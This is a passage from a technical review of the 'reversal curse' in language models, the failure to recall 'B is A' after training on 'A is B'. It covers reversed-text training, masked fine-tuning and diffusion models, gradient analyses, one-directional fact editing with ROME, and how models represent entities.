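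How well training on reversed text works depends heavily on how the text is reversed. On an artificial task with paired names, ordinary training scored 0% on the missing reverse facts. Reversing the order of all the words raised this to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Reversing the text while keeping each name's words in their original order gave 100% for both.

The group also used Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, asking the model for a person's name given all six facts. For the full name, reversing the order of all the words scored 0%, while reversing the text but keeping names intact scored 99.0%. For the surname alone, the two methods scored 99.3% and 0.3% respectively. The results differ because reversing all the words trains the model to write the surname first, while keeping names intact trains it to write the surname only after the first name.

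Neither method let the model name a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other facts, so the model never has to predict it from just one of them.

Fine-tuning on invented celebrities gave similar results. With names intact, Llama-2 7B's accuracy on reverse queries rose from 0% to 89.7% for name-first facts, but reached only 6% for description-first facts. The answers to those queries are descriptions, which the method had scrambled. With random segments, which can be long enough to hold a whole description, the model reached 99% for name-first facts and 70% for description-first facts.

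Golovneva and colleagues then pretrained versions of a model with 1.4 billion weights. One read 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others read half of that text both forwards and backwards. Asked to name the child of a celebrity's parent, the ordinary model succeeded within ten tries on 3.9% of the questions. The best model trained in both directions succeeded on 10.4%, even though names were kept intact in only 5% of its reversed text, because finding them in all of it would have taken too much computation. Spending half the training on reversed text caused a fairly small drop on nine standard benchmarks, where this model averaged 47.6% and the ordinary model 49.4%.

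Training on reversed text can also teach a model to reverse relations that hold in only one direction. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on chains of the form A ⇒ B ⇒ C, where the arrow works in one direction only. When the reversed text was unmarked, the model answered with the item on the wrong side of B 44% of the time. Putting markers around the reversed text eliminated these errors.

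### Rewriting the text or looking it up

Models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. A developer can therefore have a model restate the facts in a text in the opposite direction, then add the restatements to the training data.

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, ran an experiment that shows what such rewriting has to change. They collected 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025 and had OpenAI's o3-mini write two sets of ten paraphrases for each. One set kept the information in its original order and the other rearranged it. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and scored its answers by the share of the correct answer's words that they contained:

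| Training text | Forward questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| With paraphrases in the same order | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| With paraphrases in a new order | 72.1% | 62.8% |

Training on either set of paraphrases had almost the same effect on forward questions. Training on the rearranged set led to much better results on backward questions, so most of that gain came from the new order rather than the extra text. The same happened with three other models.

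Paraphrases are natural sentences, unlike reversed text, but someone has to pay for them and check them. They also help only with the facts they happen to rearrange. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that adding many explicit reversals could distort the statistics of the language the model learns.

Another option is to store the original texts and put the one relevant to a question in the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues build on 2025 work by Andrew Lampinen and others, who see a memory of past examples as a complement to learning in the weights. This should help with reversal because the model then works from its context. But the search has to find the sentence about Ruth from a question that mentions only Simon, and the weights still hold the relation in only one direction. Pan and colleagues add that long prompts take a lot of compute and that models use prompts less reliably as the prompts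 get longer.

### Predicting tokens in many orders

A more general approach leaves the text alone and changes which tokens the model has to predict. Suppose that a fact has just three tokens: a source A, a relation r and a target B. The rules of probability allow us to break the probability of the whole sequence into steps in any order, including these two:

$$p(A, r, B) = p(A)\,p(r \mid A)\,p(B \mid A, r) = p(B)\,p(r \mid B)\,p(A \mid r, B).$$

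Each way of breaking it up is called a factorisation, and three tokens have six. Next-token training uses only the first of the two above. The reverse query needs the last term of the second, p(A | r, B), which next-token training on this sequence never adjusts. A neural network need not give the same total for every order. Kitouni and colleagues call the resulting failure the "factorization curse", of which the reversal curse is one case.

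Their remedy is to train on all six orders. A comes last in two of them, so the model practises the missing prediction a third of the time. In practice, they hide a random share of the tokens, choosing a new share between zero and one each time, and have the model predict the hidden tokens from the rest. They show that this is equivalent to averaging over every order.

Older masked models such as Google's BERT hide a fixed share of tokens, usually 15%, so they rarely hide all of a long name. The model can then use the visible part to guess the rest. If a name has five tokens and each has an independent 15% chance of being hidden, all five are hidden about once in 13,000 times. If the share varies uniformly between zero and one across training examples, all five are hidden one time in six.

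On an artificial task with pairs of two-token items, next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. Masking a fixed share of the tokens scored about 20% in both directions, while masking a varying share scored 100% in both. Masking a varying share also let a model name people from their birth dates alone, with 68% accuracy on 10,000 invented biographies. Training on reversed text had failed at this. Varying the share probably helps because random masking sometimes hides everything except the date, which trains the model to predict the name from the date alone.

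The disadvantage is slower learning. Accuracy on the birth-date questions was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. On real Wikipedia passages, a small model trained this way scored 11% forwards and 7.9% backwards, compared with 14% and 4.3% for next-token training. Kitouni and colleagues attribute the lower forward score to the difficulty of learning many kinds of prediction at once, and suspect larger models would do better.

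### The same model with a different objective

Most comparisons between training methods also change the model. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, avoided this by using GLM, a model that supports two objectives, next-token prediction and blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model is given the text on both sides of a gap and generates the missing part from left to right.

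The researchers fine-tuned GLM on the celebrity facts from Berglund and colleagues' experiment that put the name first. With next-token prediction, both sizes of GLM scored 0% on reverse queries. With blank infilling, the 2-billion-weight model scored 88% and the 10-billion-weight model scored 74%. For each size, the facts and the pretrained weights were the same under both training methods, so neither can explain the 0% scores.

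Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama-1 to a similar objective by letting its attention heads use both earlier and later tokens during fine-tuning. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%, with no loss in the forward direction. But the method failed on description-first facts, where the model has to produce a description from a name. Although the correct description became more probable, the model still rarely wrote it.

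They suggest that the model has learned to expect many possible descriptions of one person. A simpler explanation is that they hid only 15% of the tokens, which seldom removes a whole description. Golovneva and colleagues got 70% with random segments, which favours the simpler explanation because their model had the same reason to expect many descriptions.

### Practising both directions without looking both ways

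Blank infilling trains the model to predict A from B, and it also lets attention heads attend to later text. Pan and colleagues separated these two changes with masked fine-tuning, which works on an ordinary autoregressive model. The prompt contains a passage with random tokens hidden, and the model learns to write out the complete passage. For example, the prompt might contain "___ composed 'Abyssal Melodies'", with "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" as the target. The title is then already in the context when the model predicts the name.

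The model's attention still runs only from earlier text to later text, and it still learns by next-token prediction. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on backward questions, without any paraphrases in training:

| Facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reversed text | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-first celebrities | 0.0% | 12.5% | 94.9% |
| Description-first celebrities | 2.7% | 8.8% | 92.3% |
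| Invented biographies | 0.2% | 1.1% | 59.8% |
| Wikipedia articles | 28.2% | 42.5% | 93.0% |

Three other models improved by similar amounts. Reversed text gave 12.5% for name-first celebrities, far below the 89.7% that Golovneva and colleagues got from Llama-2 7B with the same method, keeping names intact. It's unclear why, but the two experiments may have used different numbers of wordings for each fact.

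Two control experiments help explain why masked fine-tuning works. Replacing the masked passage with random tokens lowered accuracy to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so extra text in the prompt isn't enough. When the prompt contained the whole passage unmasked, the model learned nothing useful.

In the second control, where nothing is hidden, B still comes before the second mention of A, but the model can copy A from the prompt instead of working it out from B. This control supports the earlier explanation of why repeating people's names throughout their biographies didn't help Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Putting B before A in the training text only helps if B is useful for predicting A.

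Masked fine-tuning takes about twice as much computation per step as ordinary fine-tuning, because each example contains the passage twice. It also uses about a third more memory. But Pan and colleagues found that it needed fewer steps, so the total computation was similar.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models train on masked text throughout, with the masked share varying, and they write by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. The best-known example in this literature is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie and others introduced in 2025. According to Pan and colleagues, its developers reported that it beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse.

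Jeon and colleagues compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with autoregressive models. They fine-tuned each model on facts stated in one direction, then tested it in both directions. One set of facts linked parents to children, and another, T-REx, covered many kinds of relation.

| Model | Parents, forward | Parents, reverse | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
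| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The diffusion models did much better in reverse, but still worse than in the forward direction. Dream's developers built it from an autoregressive model, which may be why it gained less on T-REx. The diffusion models also learned most of the forward facts less well.

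He, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude in *DiffER* that diffusion training doesn't cure the reversal curse by itself. After they trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements like "A's parent is B", it correctly answered 92% of questions like "Who is A's parent?", but only 46.7% of those like "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of those like "Whose parent is B?"

Part of that drop comes from the wording. LLaDA scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", even though this question keeps the names in their trained order. LLaDA also went through a second training stage, where it learned to answer questions with only the answers hidden, so it practised predicting B from A but not A from B. When this stage used "B's child is whom?" instead, accuracy was 94.8% on questions asking for the child and 47.9% on questions asking for the parent. The direction of the second stage therefore largely determined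 which questions were easy, and the experiment is weaker evidence about diffusion training than it seems.

A fix from He, Wei and colleagues hides whole names at once and adds 200 reversed facts and exercises in naming the converse relation. It raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" by just 3 points, to 49.8%.

### Why does filling in the first blank help with the last one?

Masked training on "A is B" includes predicting A in "___ is B". A reverse query also has A as the answer, but it looks more like "B is ___", with the blank after B instead of before it. Jeon and colleagues point out that learning to fill the first blank doesn't obviously help with the second, so the usual explanation for why masking works is incomplete.

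They fill it by analysing a diffusion model with one attention layer. Suppose the blank is at position i and B is at position j. The amount that B adds to the score for A is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}.$$

Here Y_{A,B} stores how strongly B suggests A, and α_{i,j} is the attention weight from the blank to B. In many modern transformers, position affects only the attention weights, so "___ is B" and "B is ___" use the same stored number. Training on "___ is B" raises that number, which also helps the model complete "B is ___" as long as the blank attends to B.

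This can be made precise using the gradients of the two losses. If a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, their gradients have a positive product. For the stored numbers belonging to B, the product is

$$\alpha_{\text{fwd}}\,\alpha_{\text{rev}}\Big[\big(1-p_{\text{fwd}}(A)\big)\big(1-p_{\text{rev}}(A)\big) + \sum_{C \neq A} p_{\text{fwd}}(C)\,p_{\text{rev}}(C)\Big],$$

where "fwd" refers to the trained arrangement, "___ is B", and "rev" to "B is ___". Every term is positive, so a small enough training step on the first arrangement also improves the second. An autoregressive model trained on the same sentence raises Y_{B,A} instead, the number for how strongly A suggests B.

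The analysis predicts that the way a model represents position should matter. Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which the answer always came before the clue:

| How the model represents position | Trained arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Added to each token's vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotation of the attention vectors (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
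| Attention penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With the first method, B's vector depends on where B is, so the two arrangements don't use the same stored number. The other two methods don't change the stored number, but RoPE, which LLaDA and Dream use, changes how much attention B gets when it moves to the other side of the blank. The proof that B tends to keep enough attention after the move relies on idealised assumptions about the vectors. ALiBi doesn't change the part of the attention that depends on the words. An autoregressive model of similar size scored 99.8% and 0%.

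In LLaDA and Dream, Jeon and colleagues found that attention in the two arrangements was correlated, the gradients were aligned, and the right reverse answer became more probable during forward-only training, as the theory predicts. However, the theory explains only how a model produces A when given B, not how it learns that "parent of" is the converse of "child of" or how it avoids reversing a statement whose reverse is false. Whatever gives ALiBi its near-perfect score could be a drawback in tasks that depend on order.

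### One stored fact or two?

A model that answers forward and reverse queries correctly might have stored a single fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate links, one from Ruth to Simon and one from Simon to Ruth. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence of each.

They compared BERT-style masked training with masked fine-tuning of an autoregressive model. In each test, the model saw many facts in both orders, then had to reverse facts it had seen only in the forward order. The last column gives the accuracy when the experimenters never masked the source, so the model never had to predict it from the target.

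| Test | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of made-up words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the artificial facts, they trained both models from scratch. For the other two tests, they fine-tuned BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and Gemma-3 4B, so the difference between the middle columns may come from the models as well as the training. The 45% for celebrities is well below the scores that Pan and colleagues got with the same method, but they gave credit for partly correct answers.

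BERT's 86.4% is surprising given Jeon and colleagues' theory, because BERT adds position to each token's vector, the method that did worst in their experiment. Seeing half of the celebrity facts in both orders may have taught BERT to apply what it learned at one position to another. If so, shared storage makes this transfer easier but isn't necessary for it.

With the artificial facts, masked fine-tuning gave at least some reverse accuracy as long as the experimenters sometimes hid the source, but BERT-style training succeeded reliably only if they hid both the source and the target.

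The successful models learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", as a model that had merely linked the two words might.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared fact inside the models by comparing a forward query with the reverse query about the same fact. They recorded the vectors in the MLP layers at the point where the model fills in the missing name, then measured the angle between the two queries' vectors, averaging over 20 facts. If both queries led to one shared fact, their vectors should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. Instead they were far apart, and in the BERT-style model they were about as far apart as vectors for unrelated facts.

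This is fairly weak evidence by itself. The two queries have different answers, so their vectors must diverge at some point even if the model uses the same stored fact for both.

A second test checked whether subtracting the reverse vector from the forward one always gave a similar result, even if the two vectors were far apart. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish a fact's own reverse from an unrelated fact. For BERT-style training, it mainly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

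Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods probably store two entries. They acknowledge that their probe detects only linear patterns, so a nonlinear operation could still connect the two directions. Measured by distance, masked fine-tuning groups facts by their source more strongly, but the researchers interpret the probe as showing stronger grouping in BERT-style training.

In the theory of diffusion models, "___ is B" and "B is ___" share the link from B to A. The link from A to B is a different number, Y_{B,A}, which the model has to learn from training examples that hide B. Masking can teach both links from one sentence, and storing them as two separate entries would fit the theory.

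### What the successful remedies have in common

Every remedy here that worked by changing the model's weights trained the model to produce the source from the target. The failures show how specific that training has to be. Reversing every word taught models to write surnames but not full names. Reversed biographies taught them to name a person from six facts but not from one. Showing the whole passage in the prompt did not teach them the missing direction, because they could copy the answer.

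Left-to-right prediction therefore causes the reversal curse only in combination with the text models are usually trained on. Masked fine-tuning keeps this objective but rearranges the examples, and it raises reverse accuracy from near zero to over 90% in some tests. Ma and colleagues also used ordinary next-token training, and adding an "identity bridge" to the training data helped a model answer reverse queries.

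Even with these changes, learning A → B does not by itself teach a model B → A. Coda-Forno and colleagues showed this with a reversed version of their experiment, in which they trained a masked model on facts in the forward order, sometimes hiding the source or the relation but never the target. The model had to use the target to predict the source, but never had to predict the target. When they asked it for the target, with the sentence in the same order as in training, it scored 0%.

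## Where in the network is each direction of a fact stored?

Even masked models that answer in both directions probably store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues similarly suggested that ordinary models might store a fact as a one-way link in their MLP layers. Following one fact through a network from the prompt to the answer helps us judge this idea.

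### How a model recalls a fact

A model that reads "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J do this. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and found that the process has three steps.

First, early MLP layers add information about the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues used this vector to rank words and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

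Next, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt, "by". Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music". Geva and colleagues found the order of these steps by blocking attention from the last position to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%, with the largest effect in later layers. The attention heads often stored links between subjects and answers in their weights, so the MLP layers aren't the only place where a model stores facts.

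*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured the layers at which the relation and the entity start to control the output in four newer models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The method copies the vector at the last position of one prompt, at a given layer, into the same position of another prompt and checks how the answer changes. For example, the second prompt might ask for the capital of France. If a vector from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French", the relation already controls the output at that layer. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", the entity does too. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of swap worked more than 40% of the time for two tested layers in a row.

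| Model | Layers in total | Relation takes control | Entity takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The size of the gap depends on the cutoff. For Llama-3.2-3B, raising the cutoff from 40% to 50% shrinks the gap from 12 layers to 4, but the relation came first in every model at every cutoff Agarwal tried.

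The entity's information is in the network much earlier, at the entity's own position. Replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer 90–100% of the time in early layers, while swapping the vector at the last position did almost nothing. In the very first layers, this replacement is much like changing the word in the prompt, so it doesn't prove that the model has already retrieved the capital. In late layers the pattern reversed, because the last position had by then collected the information needed for the answer.

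### Why a prompt that starts from the target finds nothing

An MLP layer works a little like a lookup table. If x is the vector it receives, its output is a sum over its hidden units:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i^{\top} x)\, v_i.$$

Each unit has a key kᵢ, which determines which inputs it responds to, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the output when it responds. The function σ lets through mostly strong matches.

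Suppose that training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" creates a unit for this fact. An early attention head copies "Tom" into the position of "Cruise", the unit's key matches the combination, and its value makes the answer "Mary" more likely. If the prompt is instead "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", the vector at "Pfeiffer" doesn't match the key for Tom Cruise, so the unit adds nothing. The unit's value points towards "Mary", but the network compares inputs only with keys.

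To answer, the model would need a second unit, keyed by Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which the original sentence gives training no reason to create.

The network also represents the two names in different forms. The lower layers recognise a name in the prompt from several tokens at once, while the upper layers produce a name in the answer one token at a time, beginning with "Tom". Information flows from the first kind of representation to the second but not back, so on this view one should expect the reversal curse in such a network.

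Storage in a single unit is a simplification, though. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that an entity's vector must pass through for the model to answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's vector through only some of the layers and filled the skipped ones with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary.

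Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B needed several layers to recall most facts, often with gaps between those layers. Most facts also had at least one backup route through a different set of layers. So an "entry" for a fact is a chain of weights in several places, and a fact may have more than one chain. This makes a fact harder to locate, but it doesn't weaken the argument about direction, because every link in each chain runs from the name in the prompt towards the answer.

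### Editing a fact in one direction

If both directions of a fact used the same weights, changing those weights should change both answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME that rewrites a single fact in a trained model. It takes the vector k that an MLP layer computes at the last token of the subject, and works out which output v* would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the layer's output weights W to

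$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^{\top},$$

where k̂ is a version of k scaled so that k̂ᵀk = 1. For the original subject, the layer now outputs exactly v*. For any other input q, the output changes by the same vector multiplied by k̂ᵀq, which is small unless q resembles k. A reverse question starts from the other name, so the edit should barely affect it.

Meng and colleagues reported that each edit changes a fact in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. They mentioned this only as a limitation and gave no figures.

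Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured the effect with false facts. They might edit a model so that Paris is the capital of England, then ask for the capital of England. These are their results for Llama-3 8B:

| Method | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a later editing method | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
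| New fact placed in the prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The test is hard because Xu and colleagues kept only facts for which the model already knew the original reverse answer. "Paris" therefore had to become more probable than "London", which the edit did not remove. Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model gave the new answer only about half of the time, and most of its errors were the old answer. But competition from the old answer doesn't fully explain the failures, since most editing methods didn't make the new answer any more probable.

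The yes-or-no scores are higher, perhaps because a question like "Is the capital of England Paris?" contains both names, so the model can start from Paris, where the edit took effect.

ROME's one-way edits are weaker evidence about facts that a model learned in training than they may seem, because ROME writes a forward link by design. Berglund and colleagues cited these edits as a sign that models may store associations differently depending on direction, and the edits do suggest that reverse questions reach the MLP layers through different inputs. But they don't show whether ordinary training also has to write one direction at a time.

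Diffusion models are a useful comparison, because their attention runs both ways. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited facts in LLaDA and Dream and scored reverse questions:

| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both, fitted to many partly masked wordings | 63.2% | 83.6% |

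The forward edit had no effect on reverse questions. In LLaDA, a typical reverse question activated only 8% of the forward edit, as measured by k̂ᵀq above. Adding an entry keyed by the other name raised this to 56%. Two-way attention evidently lets a model learn both entries but doesn't merge them into one.

Guo and colleagues also argue that an autoregressive model can't natively express a reverse association, because it forms no key for the object of a sentence. This is true of the original sentence, where the object comes last and the model has nothing left to predict after it. But it is too strong as a general claim, because the model can form a key for the same name when that name comes first in another sentence.

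In some autoregressive models, editing a fact also changes its reverse. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* compares two models trained from scratch on facts about invented families, one that could infer missing reverse facts and one that couldn't. It reports that edits spread to related facts, including the reverse, only in the model that could infer reverse facts.

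The two networks had the same architecture but represented the facts differently. In the successful one, a probe that links two people's vectors through a matrix for each relation was over 95% accurate in the middle layers. In the other, the probe often did little better than guessing within the right family, which would be correct one time in three. The shared family names made this task easier than most, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture forces every fact to be stored, and every edit to work, in only one direction.

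### Recall that starts from names

The lookup account predicts that a model can use a fact whenever the prompt contains the item that came first in training. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found a striking exception. They fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment and tested them with open questions and with four-option multiple choice. These are the scores for Llama-3 8B:

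| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name, then description | description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description, then name | description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

(The open scores are the share of the right answer's words that the response contained. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.)

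When a model has learned a fact name first, it can't produce the name from the description, but it usually picks the right name from four options. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models understand that the name and the description belong together in both directions. But the list may just let the model work forwards from each name to its description, as in the earlier multiple-choice tests.

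The last row of the table supports this simpler explanation. After training on the statement that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, the model can usually name the composer when asked directly. Given the same description and four names to choose from, it does only slightly better than chance. It would succeed if it recalled the name from the description and then matched it to one of the options. Apparently it starts from the names instead, and for these people it has learned almost nothing in the direction from name to description.

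To check this, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The fact began with a person's name in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. One model, fine-tuned on the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and picked him.

This count alone is weak evidence because English sentences about people often start with a name. But Lin and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer through the attention heads. On questions about real celebrities, names contributed more than descriptions in the middle and later layers of both models they examined, whether the names were in the question or among the answer options.

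Training on description-first facts for 20 passes over the data instead of 3 still left multiple-choice accuracy near chance. Adding practice questions about some of the celebrities in these facts improved accuracy for those celebrities but not for the others.

A model can therefore fail to recall a fact even when the fact is in its weights and the right key is in the prompt. Recall depends partly on where the model stores the fact, but the model also has to start its search from the item that serves as the key.

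### One symbol per person

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether transformers would still fail to learn the converse if they didn't have to deal with names. They gave each person and each relation a single symbol with its own learned vector, and trained GPT-2-style models on facts made of three symbols.

The training data covered six relations, each with a converse, and two groups of people. It included every fact about the first group in both directions. For each fact about the second group, it included only one direction, chosen at random, and the test covered the other.

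Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks every possible answer by probability and scores 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all questions. It was between 0.81 and 0.98 for models with 1 to 18 layers and for 2,500 to 100,000 people in the first group. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the point in training where the models did best on the test questions. But with thousands of possible answers, guessing would score close to zero.

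This is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that next-token training can't teach reversal. Its apparent conflict with the proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, whose model also used one token per entity, may come from a difference in the training data. In their model, the target of a one-way fact appeared only as an answer. Wang and Sun chose each fact's direction at random, so most people in the second group appeared as the question in some facts and as the answer in others.

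That can't be the full explanation, because Coda-Forno and colleagues also used their entities in both roles and still got near-zero scores. They had only 1,000 entities, which may have been too few.

A small calculation suggests why a single vector per person helps. Let a and b be the vectors for A and B, and let the score for B after A be aᵀMb, where M is a matrix for the relation. Suppose the model has learned from the first group that the converse uses the flipped matrix Mᵀ. The score for A after B is then bᵀMᵀa, which equals aᵀMb, as in the bilinear code. Any training step that raises one score by moving a and b therefore raises the other by the same amount. Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved their theorem for a similar model in which the vectors were fixed and only the matrix was trained, so this could not happen.

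Now suppose the network uses one vector for a name in the prompt and another for the same name as an answer. The two scores become

$$a_{\text{in}}^{\top} M\, b_{\text{out}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_{\text{in}}^{\top} M^{\top} a_{\text{out}}.$$

The two directions no longer share an entity vector, so changing the vectors in the first does not affect the second, even if the model has learned that the relations are converses.

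### What goes wrong with names

Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten people sharing each token. Standard transformers scored 0.0% on reverse questions at every depth. Using the same vectors for input and output tokens didn't help, because a person was no longer a single token.

They propose two causes, both of which they call failures of "binding", a cognitive science term for combining scattered information into one concept. One is inconsistency between layers. The lower layers build a vector for a person from the name in the prompt, while the upper layers build a vector for the person the model is about to name. Ordinary training does nothing to make the two vectors for the same person match, so the network in effect has two separate representations of each person.

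The other is interference between similar names, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. With one symbol per person, training can adjust a person's vector directly. With names, it can only adjust the weights that turn names into vectors, and other names use those weights too. Let α and β be the activity of the hidden units in an MLP layer that produces the vectors a and b for two people. After one training step with learning rate η and loss L, the first person's vector changes by

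$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the change needed to fit the first person's facts. The second is a change meant for the other person, and its size depends on αᵀβ, the overlap between the units that the two names activate. If "Tom Smith" and "Tom Stone" activate completely different units, the overlap and the second term are both zero. If the overlap is 30% of ‖α‖², Tom Smith's vector also gets 30% of the change meant for Tom Stone's. Each further layer can add to the distortion.

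To test the first cause, Wang and Sun trained models to predict a vector for the answer instead of its tokens, a design known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A few "recognition" layers turn each name into a vector. Further layers then take the vectors for the person and the relation and predict the vector that the recognition layers would give the answer. A person therefore has the same vector in the question and the answer. These are the mean reciprocal ranks on reverse questions:

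| Recognition layers | As many further layers | Three times as many | Six times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Making the vectors consistent was enough to produce reversal, but less reliably in deeper models, as the interference account predicts. Performance also fell when more people shared each name token. When the number of people per token rose from 10 to 20, the performance of some deeper models dropped to nearly zero.

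To address the second cause, Wang and Sun replaced the last recognition MLP with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at once. Different names then activate almost entirely different units, so αᵀβ is close to zero. This greatly improved reversal. Widening the ordinary layers to about the same number of weights improved it only slightly, so the benefit came from keeping names apart, not from extra capacity. Adding a memory layer to a standard transformer that still predicted tokens didn't help at all, so inconsistency is the more basic of the two problems, at least in these models.

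The JEPA models had an easier task than the standard ones in one respect, because they only had to predict a vector closer to the right person's representation than to anyone else's and never had to write the name. The design also depends on knowing in advance where each name is and that each name belongs to exactly one person. Wang and Sun acknowledge that this helps a lot, and that a memory layer would be a hindrance if one person had several names.

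They also show where reversal could be useful. If a model has learned that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y is Z, it can add the numbers to get 8, but it must then reverse "8 is Z" to "Z is 8" before it can use Z in another sum. On problems with up to about 6,500 such facts, their small model outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts.

### Is placement a cause or a result?

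A network trained on both orders of a fact can recall it in both directions with the same layers, attention and one-way flow from input to output. Where facts are stored therefore doesn't prevent reverse recall. When a network lacks the reverse direction, it is mostly because it wasn't trained on the fact in that order.

But the gradient argument assumes that improving one of the network's predictions does nothing for the other. Wang and Sun's one-symbol models break this assumption. They were trained in the ordinary way to predict answers, with each test fact shown in only one direction, yet they could reverse those facts. They differed in how they represented a person. Training explains why the reverse link is missing, and the split between a name as input and the same name as output may explain why forward training doesn't create that link as a by-product.

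The evidence for that second part comes from small models and invented names, and Wang and Sun infer the split mainly from what happens when they remove it. A more direct test would compare the vector a large pretrained model forms when it reads "Tom Cruise" with the one it forms just before it writes "Tom Cruise". If they are right, the model should more easily reverse newly learned facts about people whose two vectors are more similar.

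## Do models learn "less than" and "previous" as well as "greater than" and "next"?

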